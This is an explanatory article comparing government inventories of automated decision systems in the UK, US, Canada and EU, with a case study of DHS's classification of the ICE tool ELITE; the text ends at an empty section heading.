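# Inventories and comparative documentation of government automated decision systems

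## What government inventories of automated decision systems are

Government inventories of automated decision systems are lists of the software that public bodies use to make decisions about people and organisations, such as who can apply for a grant or which garage an inspector visits first. Cities, national governments, universities and campaign groups keep them, usually on a public website. Amsterdam and Helsinki put two of the earliest online in 2020, and the United States federal inventory now has thousands of entries.

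An *automated decision system* is software, with or without machine learning, that makes or informs a public body's decision about people or organisations. An *inventory* is a structured list of such systems, regardless of who keeps it. Several inventories have the word "register" in their official names. An *entry* is the record of one system or one use of a system. A *field* is a piece of information that every entry should include, such as the supplier's name or the route of appeal.

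### One entry, field by field

The *Warm Homes* entry from the UK's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) is a good example because it describes a simple system. DESNZ published the entry on 30 March 2026. It covers an online eligibility checker for the Warm Homes: Local Grant, which pays for home improvements for low-income households in England.

The opening fields identify the tool and its owner. The Consumer Advice and Information Team runs it, and the form lists the senior responsible owner by job title (deputy director), not by name. A supplier, Softwire Technology Limited, built and now maintains the checker. The form also has fields for the supplier's company number, how the department procured its services and what data the supplier's staff may see.

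A member of the public answers questions about their home and household, and the website compares the answers with the scheme's rules. The home must be in England, privately owned and rated D to G for energy performance. The household must also qualify by one of three routes: a postcode in the most deprived fifth of areas, receipt of certain benefits or a similar proxy for low income, or an annual income under £36,000 (with a variant that takes housing costs into account). If the answers fit the rules, the website takes the person's contact details and passes them to the local authority, which handles the grant from there. Otherwise, the person cannot submit a referral through the service. People submit around 2,000 referral requests a month. According to the technical fields, the tool contains no machine learning.

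A questionnaire with fixed rules can turn people away as effectively as a statistical model can, as the rest of the DESNZ entry shows, though it may look out of place in a list that most people would associate with artificial intelligence. The same inventory also includes the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer, one of the examples in *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), a post on Data in Government, the UK government's data blog.

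Two fields deal with human control. In the human review field, the department explains that local authorities check the referrals they receive. People who disagree with a finding of ineligibility should contact their authority, which can pass the case back to the department if the tool appears to be wrong. In the appeals field, the department's answer for the checker itself is "No formal appeal (advice only)". That is hard to reconcile with the process description, since a person whom the tool finds ineligible cannot use it to reach the local authority. In the risks field, the department writes that it left some qualifying cases out of the tool to keep the questionnaire short, so the tool will sometimes tell eligible people that they are ineligible. The department adds that some of them will not contact their authority and may never receive the grant.

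The department deserves credit for publishing this, but its other answers are less informative. It put "N/A" for "previous process", although in the next field it explains that it adapted the tool from one for an earlier grant. For performance, it names a sensible measure, the percentage of cases in which the outcome matches the policy, but doesn't give the percentage. The entry appeared almost a year after the tool's planned public launch on 1 April 2025.

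### Who keeps the lists

*Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024), written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, counted 69 active inventories in the Americas, Europe and Oceania. To be included, a list only had to be online and give the name and purpose of each system and the public body behind it. A Catalan health observatory that had identified 156 AI tools did not qualify because it published only statistics about them.

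Some official inventories, including the United States federal inventory, are required by law or binding policy. Since 2016, French law has required public agencies to list their main decision-making algorithms and publish the rules behind them, though Open Government Partnership's *Building Public Algorithm Registers* describes agencies struggling to comply, partly because they lack guidance. Other official inventories are voluntary, as the first ones in Amsterdam and Helsinki were. In Britain, according to Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, central departments and some of the public bodies attached to them must publish entries, while publication is only recommended for the wider public sector.

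Researchers or campaigners compile independent inventories. Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez in Chile keeps one that, as of 2024, included the algorithm that assigns children to schools and an early-warning system for pupils at risk of dropping out. Outside compilers cannot compel agencies to answer, so they rely on information that is already public or that officials release on request. Agencies that fill in their own forms know far more about their systems, but their entries are self-reported.

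Publication separates all of these from ordinary internal record-keeping. Ontario, for example, requires its ministries to report their AI uses to a central ministry every year, but those reports are not public. Without a public list, people have to request information about a system, and they do not always get it. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena report that Chile's transparency council began to explore other instruments partly because it was receiving more complaints about unfulfilled requests for information on processes involving automated systems.

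### From two cities to national governments

In the summer of 2020, before governments took up the idea, the digital-rights organisations AlgorithmWatch and Access Now presented the European Commission's expert group on AI with a similar proposal. That September, Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) presented the City of Amsterdam Algorithm Register and the City of Helsinki AI Register in *Public AI Registers*, and wrote that they believed no government organisation had done this before. France's legal duty to publish a list was older, but that did not mean a list had been published.

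The white paper is still a useful guide to what an inventory is for. The two cities had more than thirty AI projects under way between them. According to the white paper, the relevant information about many government algorithms either did not exist or was available only to the development team, so somebody would have to write it down to complete an entry. The white paper proposes fields for purpose and impact, accountability, datasets, data processing, non-discrimination, human oversight and risks. It also calls for an explanation of individual outcomes wherever a highly automated system has a large effect on people. Most of these fields appear in some form in later inventories.

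Haataja and colleagues also wrote that an inventory does not by itself remedy the harms caused by algorithms or incomplete data. They had not settled how much detail to publish, and they expected that suppliers' intellectual property claims might require renegotiating contracts. Every system in the two inventories had at least reached the pilot stage, so residents had no chance to comment on a system before it was built.

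The United States followed within three months. The White House's *Executive Order 13960* (2020), dated 3 December, required each federal agency outside defence and intelligence to list its non-classified, non-sensitive uses of AI every year and to publish the list as far as law and policy allowed. Agencies also had to check existing applications against the order's principles and, within 120 days of finishing the list, plan how to fix or retire any that fell short. *Agencies Begin to Comply with 2020 Executive Order on AI Transparency* (Winters, 2022) gives the first deadlines as August 2021 for preparing the inventories and December 2021 for publishing them. The article appeared in August 2022, eight months after the later deadline.

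Congress has since written the duty into law in the Advancing American AI Act. Each agency posts its own file. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, released its 2025 list on its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* page (2026) in February and replaced the spreadsheet in May. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then combines the files and counts the *use cases*. A use case is one purpose for which an agency uses a system. The combined inventory for 2025 has 3,611 use cases from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 use cases the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About half of them, 1,818, are in deployment or pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The rest should be projects that are still in development or that agencies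 have retired, because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list those too.

The United Kingdom began with a template that public bodies could fill in and publish. Data in Government's *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard?* (2021) introduced the template, which is now called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Officials had first run workshops with outside experts, then a three-week study in which members of the public designed transparency measures. One recommendation from the study was to split the information into two tiers, a short plain account for everyone and a detailed one for specialists. The Warm Homes entry therefore has a brief summary followed by nearly fifty numbered fields.

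Publication was slow while it was voluntary. In 2025 the government made it mandatory for central departments and some bodies attached to them. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports just over 70 entries in May 2025. By the end of that year, departments had published entries for every tool they had identified as of March that fell within the rules. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, reports 125 entries.

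Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat released the first federal AI Register in November 2025 as what it called a minimum viable product. The register was a rough dataset, compiled from several existing sources, for the public to comment on. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, counts 409 entries with 23 data categories each, counting French and English versions of the same categories separately. The consultation closed on 31 March 2026.

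Scassa also describes the other national efforts. The Netherlands has a searchable national database with entries from central and municipal government, 13 of them related to policing. Norway calls its list of public-sector AI projects an "overview" and warns that it is a work in progress. For France, she points to an inventory under the Observatoire des algorithmes publics (the observatory of public algorithms). Some French cities have also published their own, including Antibes, whose list had seven algorithms.

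### What an inventory is not

An impact assessment examines a single system in depth to anticipate the harm it could do, often before anyone uses it. An inventory entry may refer to one. The DESNZ entry, for example, summarises the checker's data protection assessment. But the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transparency mechanisms for UK public-sector algorithmic decision-making systems* found that data protection assessments themselves were not typically available to the public.

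In an audit, someone other than the author checks whether the account is true or the rules have been followed. An auditor can examine either a system or an inventory of systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, reviewed the AI inventories of 23 civilian agencies and recommended that 15 of them add missing information and bring their data into line with the guidance.

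An incident database collects failures and controversies, so it omits systems with no publicly known problems. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena acknowledge that such databases also contribute to transparency, but exclude them from their count because their study covers lists of the algorithms that public bodies use.

### Four questions to ask of a system

The forms differ too much to compare directly. Readers can compare the systems by asking the same four questions about each one, whatever the local form covers.

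An automated system may settle a claim by itself, rank cases for an official to review, or only draft a letter. Its name is a poor guide to which of these it does. The "eligibility checker" at DESNZ, for example, closes the online route to the grant, although its name suggests that it only gives advice. Someone who has been turned down needs to know whether a rule or an official made the decision, because each calls for a different argument.

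Readers want to know who sets a system's objectives, who is responsible for each part of the work, and whether an official has to approve the output before it takes effect. In the Warm Homes case, the department specifies the rules, Softwire turns them into code and the local authority takes the grant forward. A complaint about the income threshold is a matter for the department and one about a software fault may be a matter for Softwire, but the person affected deals mainly with the local authority.

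*Intervention* means checking, changing, stopping or reversing what a system does or what is decided with it. People needed ways to intervene when Australia's Robodebt scheme generated false debts against people on benefits, and when the algorithm that estimated British exam grades in 2020 unfairly favoured pupils at private schools. *Designing transparency for government AI* cites both cases and argues that opacity made many such controversies worse. Inventories vary in how often they collect information about intervention. The British form has a field for appeals in which the department writes its own answer. The federal form in the United States has a multiple-choice question about appeals and another about fail-safes, but agencies must answer them only for fully deployed use cases that are *high-impact*, meaning that their output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects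 on rights or safety. Government Executive counts 445 high-impact use cases at all stages, so the appeals question was compulsory for at most one entry in eight.

An empty field can mean that the agency has no answer, that the question does not apply, or that the agency is withholding the answer. OMB allows agencies to remove details or whole use cases from the public version where disclosure law permits, but not to prevent embarrassment or conceal inefficiency. The right response depends on why the field is empty. A journalist can request a document that exists, but a test that nobody ran is a matter for the agency's managers or auditors. For the Warm Homes checker, a reader cannot tell whether the department never measured how often the tool gets eligibility right or measured it and left the figure out.

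## Which systems get an entry, and what one entry covers

A government setting up an inventory has to decide which technology counts and what a single entry describes. It can include only what the law calls AI, or any software that helps to decide a case. An entry can describe a product such as a chatbot, one use of that product, or a whole process, such as how a council allocates school places. Governments have chosen differently, so a system that has an entry in London may have none in Washington or Brussels.

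### Four scope tests

The British test usually depends more on how a tool is used than on how complex it is. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the guidance for public bodies that fill in the form, asks for an entry if a tool has "significant influence on a decision-making process with direct or indirect public effect" or interacts directly with the public. To judge public effect, officials consider whether the tool could have a legal or economic impact on people or organisations, for instance by changing who is eligible for a programme. The technology can be AI, a statistical model or another "complex algorithm". Departments may also publish entries for tools that fall outside the test.

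In the United States, a system must first count as AI to get an entry. OMB defines an AI use case as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, deliver its services, improve decisions or benefit the public. It refers agencies to the definition of AI in the defence authorisation act for 2019. Almost everything an agency does advances its mission, so once software counts as AI, the rest of the use case definition excludes very little. Agencies must list AI embedded in a larger application and AI that a contractor built. They must also list projects still in development, whereas the British team keeps those records internal until a pilot begins. If officials are unsure, OMB tells them to err on the side of inclusion.

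In the United States, OMB exempts defence and intelligence agencies and lets other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is also exempt, but agencies must list a research project if its purpose is to develop a particular application for their own use, if it already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if they have an approved agreement to bring it into operation. For example, an agency can leave out a model its scientists train to study cloud formation, but must list one they build for its inspectors.

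Canada has not settled the scope of its AI Register. Scassa discusses which uses of generative AI it should cover. One option is to distinguish occasional from systematic use. An official who translates a single email with AI would not need an entry, but a department that routinely translates its foreign-language letters that way might. Another option is to consider whether the use has a public-facing side. Scassa warns that this is hard to apply, because an internal summary can shape a white paper.

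An older Canadian instrument, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, has a much clearer test. It applies to any automated system "used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client", whether or not the system contains AI. In *Are We Regulating the Right Digital Systems?*, Bello y Villarino, Weatherall and colleagues (2025) call it the standout exception among regulatory schemes that cover almost only AI.

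### The European Union database

The European Union's test is narrow on both technology and use. Its AI Act, a 2024 law that covers companies as well as governments, provides for a central database of "high-risk" AI systems. For the database, that means AI used for certain purposes in listed areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The company that supplies a system can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for an assessment, but must still register it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, kept that duty but cut two fields from the form.

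Part of the database will be closed to the public. Entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section and contain fewer fields. Only supervisory authorities can see them, according to the project website, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*. The public therefore cannot look up some of the systems with the most serious consequences for individuals, but regulators at least have a record of them, which the American exclusions for defence and intelligence do not provide.

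The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The dates moved because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards had appeared by that update. Systems already in service before the new dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so an existing benefits system could stay outside the rules for more than three years from now.

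The database is also late. Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported in July that the Commission would set it up in the second half of 2027. He also noted that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the separate article that contains the duty to register, so suppliers could in theory have had to register since 2 August 2026. But lawmakers also postponed the article that defines "high-risk", and it is hard to see what anyone would have to register without that definition.

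A proof-of-concept site is already online, but its entries look like test data. For example, the European Commission's *Deployments* page lists a "Top AI Candidate Selection Manager" from an organisation called "HRAIS DEPLOYER1". Researchers can study the database's design now, but they cannot use it to look up a system until the finished version opens.

### Three hard cases

The British guidance gives an example of how a tool's use can determine whether it needs an entry. A tool that turns images of handwriting into text probably does not need one if a department uses it to digitise old documents for an archive. It might need one if staff use it to read paper application forms for a public service, because poor performance on some people's handwriting could affect whether their applications succeed. An American agency would list both uses if the tool counts as AI, since the federal definition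 does not require an effect on the public. In Europe, the supplier of the form-reading version might argue that it performs a narrow procedural task and register it as exempt.

It is less clear whether a calculator with fixed rules and no machine learning gets an entry. The UK has an entry for the Warm Homes eligibility checker, and the government's worked example for officials describes a similar tool, which a fictional council uses to assign secondary school places under its existing admissions criteria. A US federal agency would have to list such a tool only if it met the statutory definition of AI. The European database would probably omit it, because the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act exclude rules-based systems, even when the result has serious consequences. Canada's directive would cover a federal calculator, so the department should assess its impact, but the AI Register might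 not list it.

Suppose five departments adopt the same chatbot to answer questions from the public. In Britain, each public body records the tools it uses, so the chatbot should have five entries. In the United States, agencies count purposes, so the chatbot could have ten entries if each of five agencies used it for two purposes. Under the European design, the supplier creates one record for the system, and there is another for each public authority that uses it. The chatbot would have six records if it were high-risk and none if it were not. Many chatbots would not be high-risk, although the AI Act separately requires that people be told when they are talking to a machine.

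The European arrangement is the best of these for tracing a fault in a product that several authorities use. Someone who learns of the fault could go from the supplier's record to every public authority that has registered its use of the product. In the British and American inventories, they would have to search for the supplier's name and could miss entries where a department had spelled it differently.

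None of the four inventories uses a single entry for a whole decision process. If a benefit claim passes through a text reader, an eligibility calculator and a fraud model, the three tools may have three entries or fewer, and no official has to describe their combined effect. The British form partly addresses this with a question about how each tool fits into the wider process.

### How much an AI-only test misses

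The best evidence on this comes from a survey commissioned by the New South Wales ombudsman, which asked every state department, agency and local council to name the automated systems it used in administrative decisions affecting the public, whatever the technology. Bello y Villarino and colleagues combined the answers with the ombudsman's follow-up data and kept the 163 systems that state departments and agencies were using or developing in early 2024. Police systems are missing because the ombudsman has no mandate over the police.

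One researcher read a short description of each system and judged, in separate rounds over several weeks, whether it was high-risk under the European law, whether it posed "potential elevated risk" under the state's own AI assessment framework, and whether it was AI by the European definition. The state framework has six indicators of risk, and a system that meets any one of them counts as posing "potential elevated risk". The indicators include directly influencing an administrative decision, using sensitive data and being able to cause harm if the system fails.

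For 113 systems, the researcher could answer both the state's risk question and the AI question.

| | Not AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Potential elevated risk | 29 | 20 |
| No potential elevated risk | 34 | 30 |

Of the 49 systems with elevated risk, 29 were not AI. AI systems were only slightly less likely to have elevated risk than the others (40% compared with 46%). The 29 non-AI systems include software that registers a birth automatically if the parents' submission meets all the rules, and a partly automated decision tree that helps prison staff classify inmates. The state framework applies only to AI, so agencies would not have to put these systems through its risk assessment. Bello y Villarino and colleagues stress that they have no evidence that any of the 29 was badly designed or harmful.

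The three-fifths figure is rough. A second researcher rechecked the state risk rating for 34 systems and agreed on 18 of them (53%), compared with about a third expected by chance. In most of the disagreements, one of the two could not tell. They gave opposite answers in only four cases, three of them chatbots. The second researcher did not recheck the AI judgement, on which the figure depends just as heavily. That judgement is not always obvious, because the Commission's guidelines exclude basic data processing but include "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", and a one-line description that mentions rules or a decision tree may not show which of the two a system is. Still, even if a third of the 29 systems were AI, about 40% of the elevated-risk group would remain outside the definition.

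An AI-only inventory can also include systems that do not belong in it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found two cybersecurity entries in the Department of Homeland Security's inventory, and officials admitted that one was not AI. Two entries are far too few to estimate an error rate. The department reviewed use cases before adding them but did not check whether they were AI, the defining criterion for the inventory. In October 2024, after GAO recommended a fix, the department issued guidance that makes an inventory manager in each of its components responsible for accuracy. That manager must consult people who know the technology before adding a use case.

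### Collective reporting of common tools

Requiring an entry for every system that uses AI becomes unwieldy when AI is built into common office software. OMB concluded that agencies could not practicably report each instance of off-the-shelf AI separately. Its 2025 guidance therefore lists twenty common uses that an agency may report once each, even if many of its offices have them. These include scheduling meetings, sorting email, drafting documents, summarising long reports, writing code and unlocking a phone with facial recognition. High-impact uses still need their own entries.

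One example is the *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) from the United States International Trade Commission (USITC), a small agency that investigates whether imports harm American industries. The inventory consists of one table covering eleven of the twenty common uses, with no individual use cases. For each common use, the commission names the product and estimates the number of licences or users, always as "1-100". Nine rows name Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and the other two name a news service and a travel-booking platform.

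That is enough for most of these uses, since few readers would want a full entry on how the commission's staff book flights. But the rows name activities without saying what they are for. "Summarizing the key points of a lengthy report" could refer to a trade magazine or to evidence in an import investigation. Scassa's distinction would help here. She argues that government bodies should disclose the systematic use of generative AI to summarise evidence or submissions, and that such a use might call for an impact assessment. Under the American rule, that use would need its own entry only if the agency judged it high-impact.

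### Broad or narrow

There are reasonable arguments for limiting an inventory to AI. AI systems can act with some autonomy, change as they learn and produce results that are hard to explain, so they may deserve separate attention. A law that binds companies across a continent also needs a fairly clear scope. And every extra entry takes up officials' time and makes the important ones harder to find.

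The arguments for covering all automated decisions seem stronger, at least for the public sector. Simple systems have already done serious harm. Besides Robodebt, Bello y Villarino and colleagues cite the New South Wales system that automatically took debts from people's bank accounts. They also point out that officials may not know whether a product contains AI, and that a supplier can add it in a later update. If AI systems require extra paperwork, officials have a reason to classify a borderline system as not AI, or to keep an old rules-based system when a newer one would work better.

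The extra work looks manageable if the inventory also has a use test. The UK government says most teams need three to five hours to write an entry once they have the information. At that rate, writing entries for all 163 systems in the New South Wales study would take roughly 500 to 800 hours, or at most about half of one official's working year. Collecting the information and getting approval to publish would take more time, perhaps a lot more.

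A use test has difficulties too. The two New South Wales researchers disagreed about an online wills system that selects documents for a senior colleague to examine. One thought it influenced an administrative decision, while the other thought this was possible but unlikely because the senior colleague still made the decision. British officials make the same kind of judgement when they decide whether a tool has "significant influence", and they could also reasonably disagree.

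Much of the case for a narrow scope is about the burden of regulation through risk assessments, audits and penalties. Bello y Villarino and colleagues argue for a broad scope even in regulation. An inventory is much less of a burden because a public body only has to describe what it uses. The inventory can cover every system that affects the public and record each system's type of technology, so that readers interested only in AI can filter out the rest.

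## What the system does in a decision

Filtering an inventory by type of technology tells readers little about what happens to a person's case. Readers need to distinguish a system's technique, task and role, which entries often mix together. The *technique* is the method the software uses, such as a large language model (software trained on vast amounts of text to read and write language). The *task* is what the software does with its input, such as extracting an address from a document. The *role* is the part the output plays in a decision. For example, a clerk might use an extracted address to post a letter, while an immigration officer might use it to choose which house to visit.

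In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied every entry in Canada's AI Register. Their word cloud of the systems' reported capabilities mixes techniques, such as natural language processing, with tasks, such as translation and search. The US Department of Homeland Security's inventory has separate fields for the type of AI and the topic area, according to the *Glossary* for an online copy of the inventory. Neither field shows a system's role in a decision, because the topic is only a broad area of work.

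For example, three DHS entries from 2025 have law enforcement as their topic. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* and *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*.

| Use case | Technique | Task | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting | Generative AI | Extracts addresses from criminal records | Presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact |
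| AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing | Generative AI | Summarises and sorts incoming tips | Not high-impact |
| Open Source and Social Media Analysis | Natural language processing | Finds possible matches for analysts to review | High-impact |

In all three cases the software supplies information and a person decides what to do with it. The labels differ because DHS judged that the information matters more in some decisions than in others. A reader needs a way to describe the software's role in each decision to check that judgement.

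### Two ways to describe the role

Das and colleagues use a framework called ADMAPS, short for "algorithmic decision-making adapted for the public sector". It also covers officials' discretion and the bureaucracy around a system, but the part that matters here divides decision support into four kinds:

- *Informing* means finding, summarising or drafting material. CANChat, a chatbot from Canada's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator that several other departments have adopted or adapted, does this.
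- *Predicting* means estimating a risk or an outcome. Canada's border agency scores the risk of low-value courier parcels.
- *Recommending* means proposing or directing the next step, or routing cases. A security screening tool at the same agency picks out "pre-determined areas of concern".
- *Automating a task* means taking over a piece of procedure. The environment department converts scanned wildlife trade permits into structured data.

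The boundaries between the four kinds are not sharp. One tool highlights "essential details" in employers' applications to hire foreign workers. Das and colleagues classified it as recommending, but another reader might say that it only informs. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so it is unclear how consistently other people would sort systems into the four kinds.

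Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed an older scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), a paper on how people work with machines in settings such as aircraft cockpits. They divide a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each stage can be automated to a different degree, from not at all to fully. The scale for selecting a decision has ten levels. At level 1 the person gets no help from the computer. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries that option out if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

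An entry from Employment and Social Development Canada shows how the two schemes differ. The department has a machine-learning tool for its unemployment insurance programme that works on "identifying cases where a recalculation will not result in any change". Das and colleagues classify it as predicting. The four stages give this result:

| Stage | What the tool does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
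| Acquiring information | Works on existing cases | Unclear |
| Analysing information | Estimates whether a recalculation would change anything | High |
| Selecting a decision | Perhaps decides that nobody needs to recalculate | Unclear |
| Carrying it out | Perhaps closes the case | Unclear |

The description fits at least three arrangements. An official might check every case that the tool picks out, the department might move those cases to the back of the queue, or the software might close them without anyone looking at them. If the tool wrongly picks out a claimant whose payment should have changed, an official could catch the mistake in the first arrangement, but probably nobody would in the last.

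ADMAPS is quick to apply and works with the text that departments already publish. A reader could use it to find every predictive tool in the Canadian register in a few days. But "predicting" fits all three arrangements, although the last would also count as automating a task. The four stages distinguish the arrangements, but applying them requires facts that the register does not collect. Das and colleagues list the register's fields, including users, status, capabilities, data sources, results and vendor, and no field records what an official does with the output.

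Neither scheme measures how much an output influences a decision. A tool that only acquires information can determine the outcome if the official has no other information, and an official can ignore a firm recommendation. Lawmakers have tried to define that influence.

### Three legal wordings

The narrowest wording is "solely automated". The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a qualified right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The rule does not cover a system if an official really considers each case, but it should still apply if the official merely clicks "approve". Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes this explicit with a test of "meaningful human involvement". The EU's Court of Justice has also interpreted the wording broadly, ruling in a 2023 case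 about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The American wordings are broader. "Control or significantly influence" covers a system that shapes the outcome even though a person decides. "A principal basis" is narrower, since the system's output must be one of the main grounds for the decision. It need not be the most important one, because the phrase uses "a" rather than "the".

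Suppose a benefits office uses a model to select one claim in ten for a fraud check, and an official then reads each selected file and decides whether to stop payment. No decision is solely automated. The model significantly influences the outcome because nobody reads the files it doesn't select. It is clearly a principal basis for opening an investigation, but it may not be one for stopping the payment if the official relies on bank statements.

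### What changed in 2025

In 2024, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* defined "rights-impacting" AI as AI whose output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on a particular person or organisation, and it used the same phrase to define "safety-impacting" AI. Brookings, a research institute in Washington, gives a simpler account, in which the wording changed from "control or significantly influence" in 2024 to "the principal basis" in 2025.

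An appendix listed purposes such as identifying criminal suspects and assessing immigration risk. If an agency used AI to "control or significantly influence" one of those activities, OMB presumed the AI was rights- or safety-impacting. The agency could rebut the presumption by showing that the AI did not meet the definition, but it needed a documented risk assessment of that system. Agencies therefore had to explain systems covered by the appendix's broad wording, but only those that met the narrower definition had to follow the stricter rules.

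*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which replaced the 2024 memorandum, merged the two categories into "high-impact" and used "a principal basis" in both the definition and the presumption. An agency now presumes that a use is high-impact if it has a listed purpose and the AI serves as a principal basis for a decision. This is nearly circular, because a use that meets the second condition already meets most of the definition. Read literally, the presumption does not apply if an agency thinks its tool only supports a decision, so the agency has nothing to rebut. If the presumption does apply, an official has to submit written documentation to claim an exemption, but the new memorandum, unlike the 2024 one, does not specify a risk assessment.

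The 2025 definition is broader in one respect. The 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI required a decision "concerning a specific individual or entity", and Vought dropped that condition. A decision to send officers to a neighbourhood could therefore count without concerning a named person, provided it significantly affected people's rights.

Both sides of the later argument can quote the memorandum. Vought writes that a high-impact determination is possible "whether there is or is not human oversight". But he adds in a footnote that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without meeting the high-impact definition, if its output is not actually a principal basis for the decision.

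### The ELITE entry

Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting (ELITE) is a tool from the software company Palantir that ICE has used since June 2025. It uses large language models to extract addresses from documents such as rap sheets and warrants. According to DHS, the outputs are "enriched leads that include AI-extracted addresses". Officers decide which leads are actionable and share those with other offices to coordinate enforcement operations.

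*DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises reporting by the news site 404 Media, which obtained a user guide for ELITE. The reporting describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for the address. The EFF, a digital-rights group, says the tool receives addresses from the federal health department. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces a passage from the guide that describes ELITE as a tool for "identifying and prioritizing high-value targets".

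DHS gives a paragraph of reasons for deciding that ELITE is not high-impact. They amount to three stated premises and one unstated one:

1. The AI's outputs are limited to addresses in a standard format.
2. Officers review and validate the outputs before they decide what to do.
3. Enforcement decisions rest on a full investigation, in which people also validate the source of the outputs.
4. An output that people check and combine with other evidence is not a principal basis for a decision.

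DHS may well be right that the AI outputs only addresses. Vought applies the rules only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, not to everything in the same application. The map and the dossiers might be ordinary software, in which case DHS and 404 Media could both be right. The address score, which DHS does not mention in the entry, is harder to classify. If a statistical model produces the score, it probably counts as AI, and the AI then outputs more than addresses.

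Even if the AI produces only addresses, an address could still be a principal basis for deciding which house officers visit, though it is a weak reason to deport someone. If the software pulls an old address from a warrant, officers may arrive at the home of a family with no connection to the case. DHS refers only to "enforcement decisions" and doesn't distinguish between deciding whom to pursue and deciding where to go.

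The premise about review plausibly describes the procedure, but DHS gives no figures on how many leads officers reject or correct. The value of review also depends on what officers check. An officer who compares the extracted address with the warrant can confirm that the software copied it correctly, but not that the person still lives there. Review cannot justify the exemption by itself, because Vought allows a system to be high-impact even with human oversight.

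The main factual dispute is how far ICE relies on a full investigation. If officers begin with a named person and a case file, ELITE may save them an hour of searching. If they begin by searching the map for places with many potential targets, as 404 Media reports, the software helps determine where they investigate. Biometric Update's *ICE using data and probability to decide where to detain and arrest people* argues that ICE uses the tool in the second way and that this favours whole neighbourhoods over particular addresses. According to 404 Media, the law group Just Futures Law has sued for records, including unredacted communications between ICE and Palantir. Those records might help settle the dispute.

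The unstated premise is the weakest. DHS begins its explanation with "a principal basis" and ends it with "a primary basis", which sounds closer to the single main reason. A decision can have several principal bases, so pointing to other evidence does not rule one out. DHS did not follow this premise for CBP's social media tool, which it labelled high-impact even though officers review the tool's results and DHS describes them as "only one section of data among many". DHS could reply that the social media tool finds new information about people, while ELITE only tidies up information the government already holds. That distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the kind of output rather than on human review.

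The label also affects what an entry reports. The social media entry has a risk management section, where DHS reports that testing and an impact assessment are in progress and that an appeal process exists. The ELITE entry has no such section.

### What the critics get right

In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026), an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, challenges the premise about review on different grounds. Froude argues that officers cannot judge an output independently because they cannot unsee it. By the time it appears, the software has already selected what to include and what to ignore. This shows that outputs influence officers, but not that every output is a principal basis for their decisions. If it did, an ordinary search engine would be high-impact whenever an officer used one, and the label would no longer distinguish some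 systems from others.

Froude's example of a surveillance tower is more convincing. The tower scans the border, decides whether an object is likely to be a person and alerts agents. DHS says the tower is not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents. Froude answers that agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go. This suggests asking whether the official would have acted on this person or place without the system. For most of the tower's alerts, the answer is probably no. For ELITE, it depends on whether officers start from a name or from the map.

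Some criticism of DHS goes too far. DHS classified Mobile Fortify, a face- and fingerprint-matching app that immigration agents use, as high-impact, although Froude writes that it has declined to classify its AI-driven immigration enforcement tools that way. In the ELITE entry, DHS mainly argues that the AI's output is not a principal basis for enforcement, while accepting that enforcement affects people. That is a narrower claim than the one Hendrix reads in the entry, that a tool for choosing which neighbourhoods to raid has no "significant effects".

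### How often agencies drop the label

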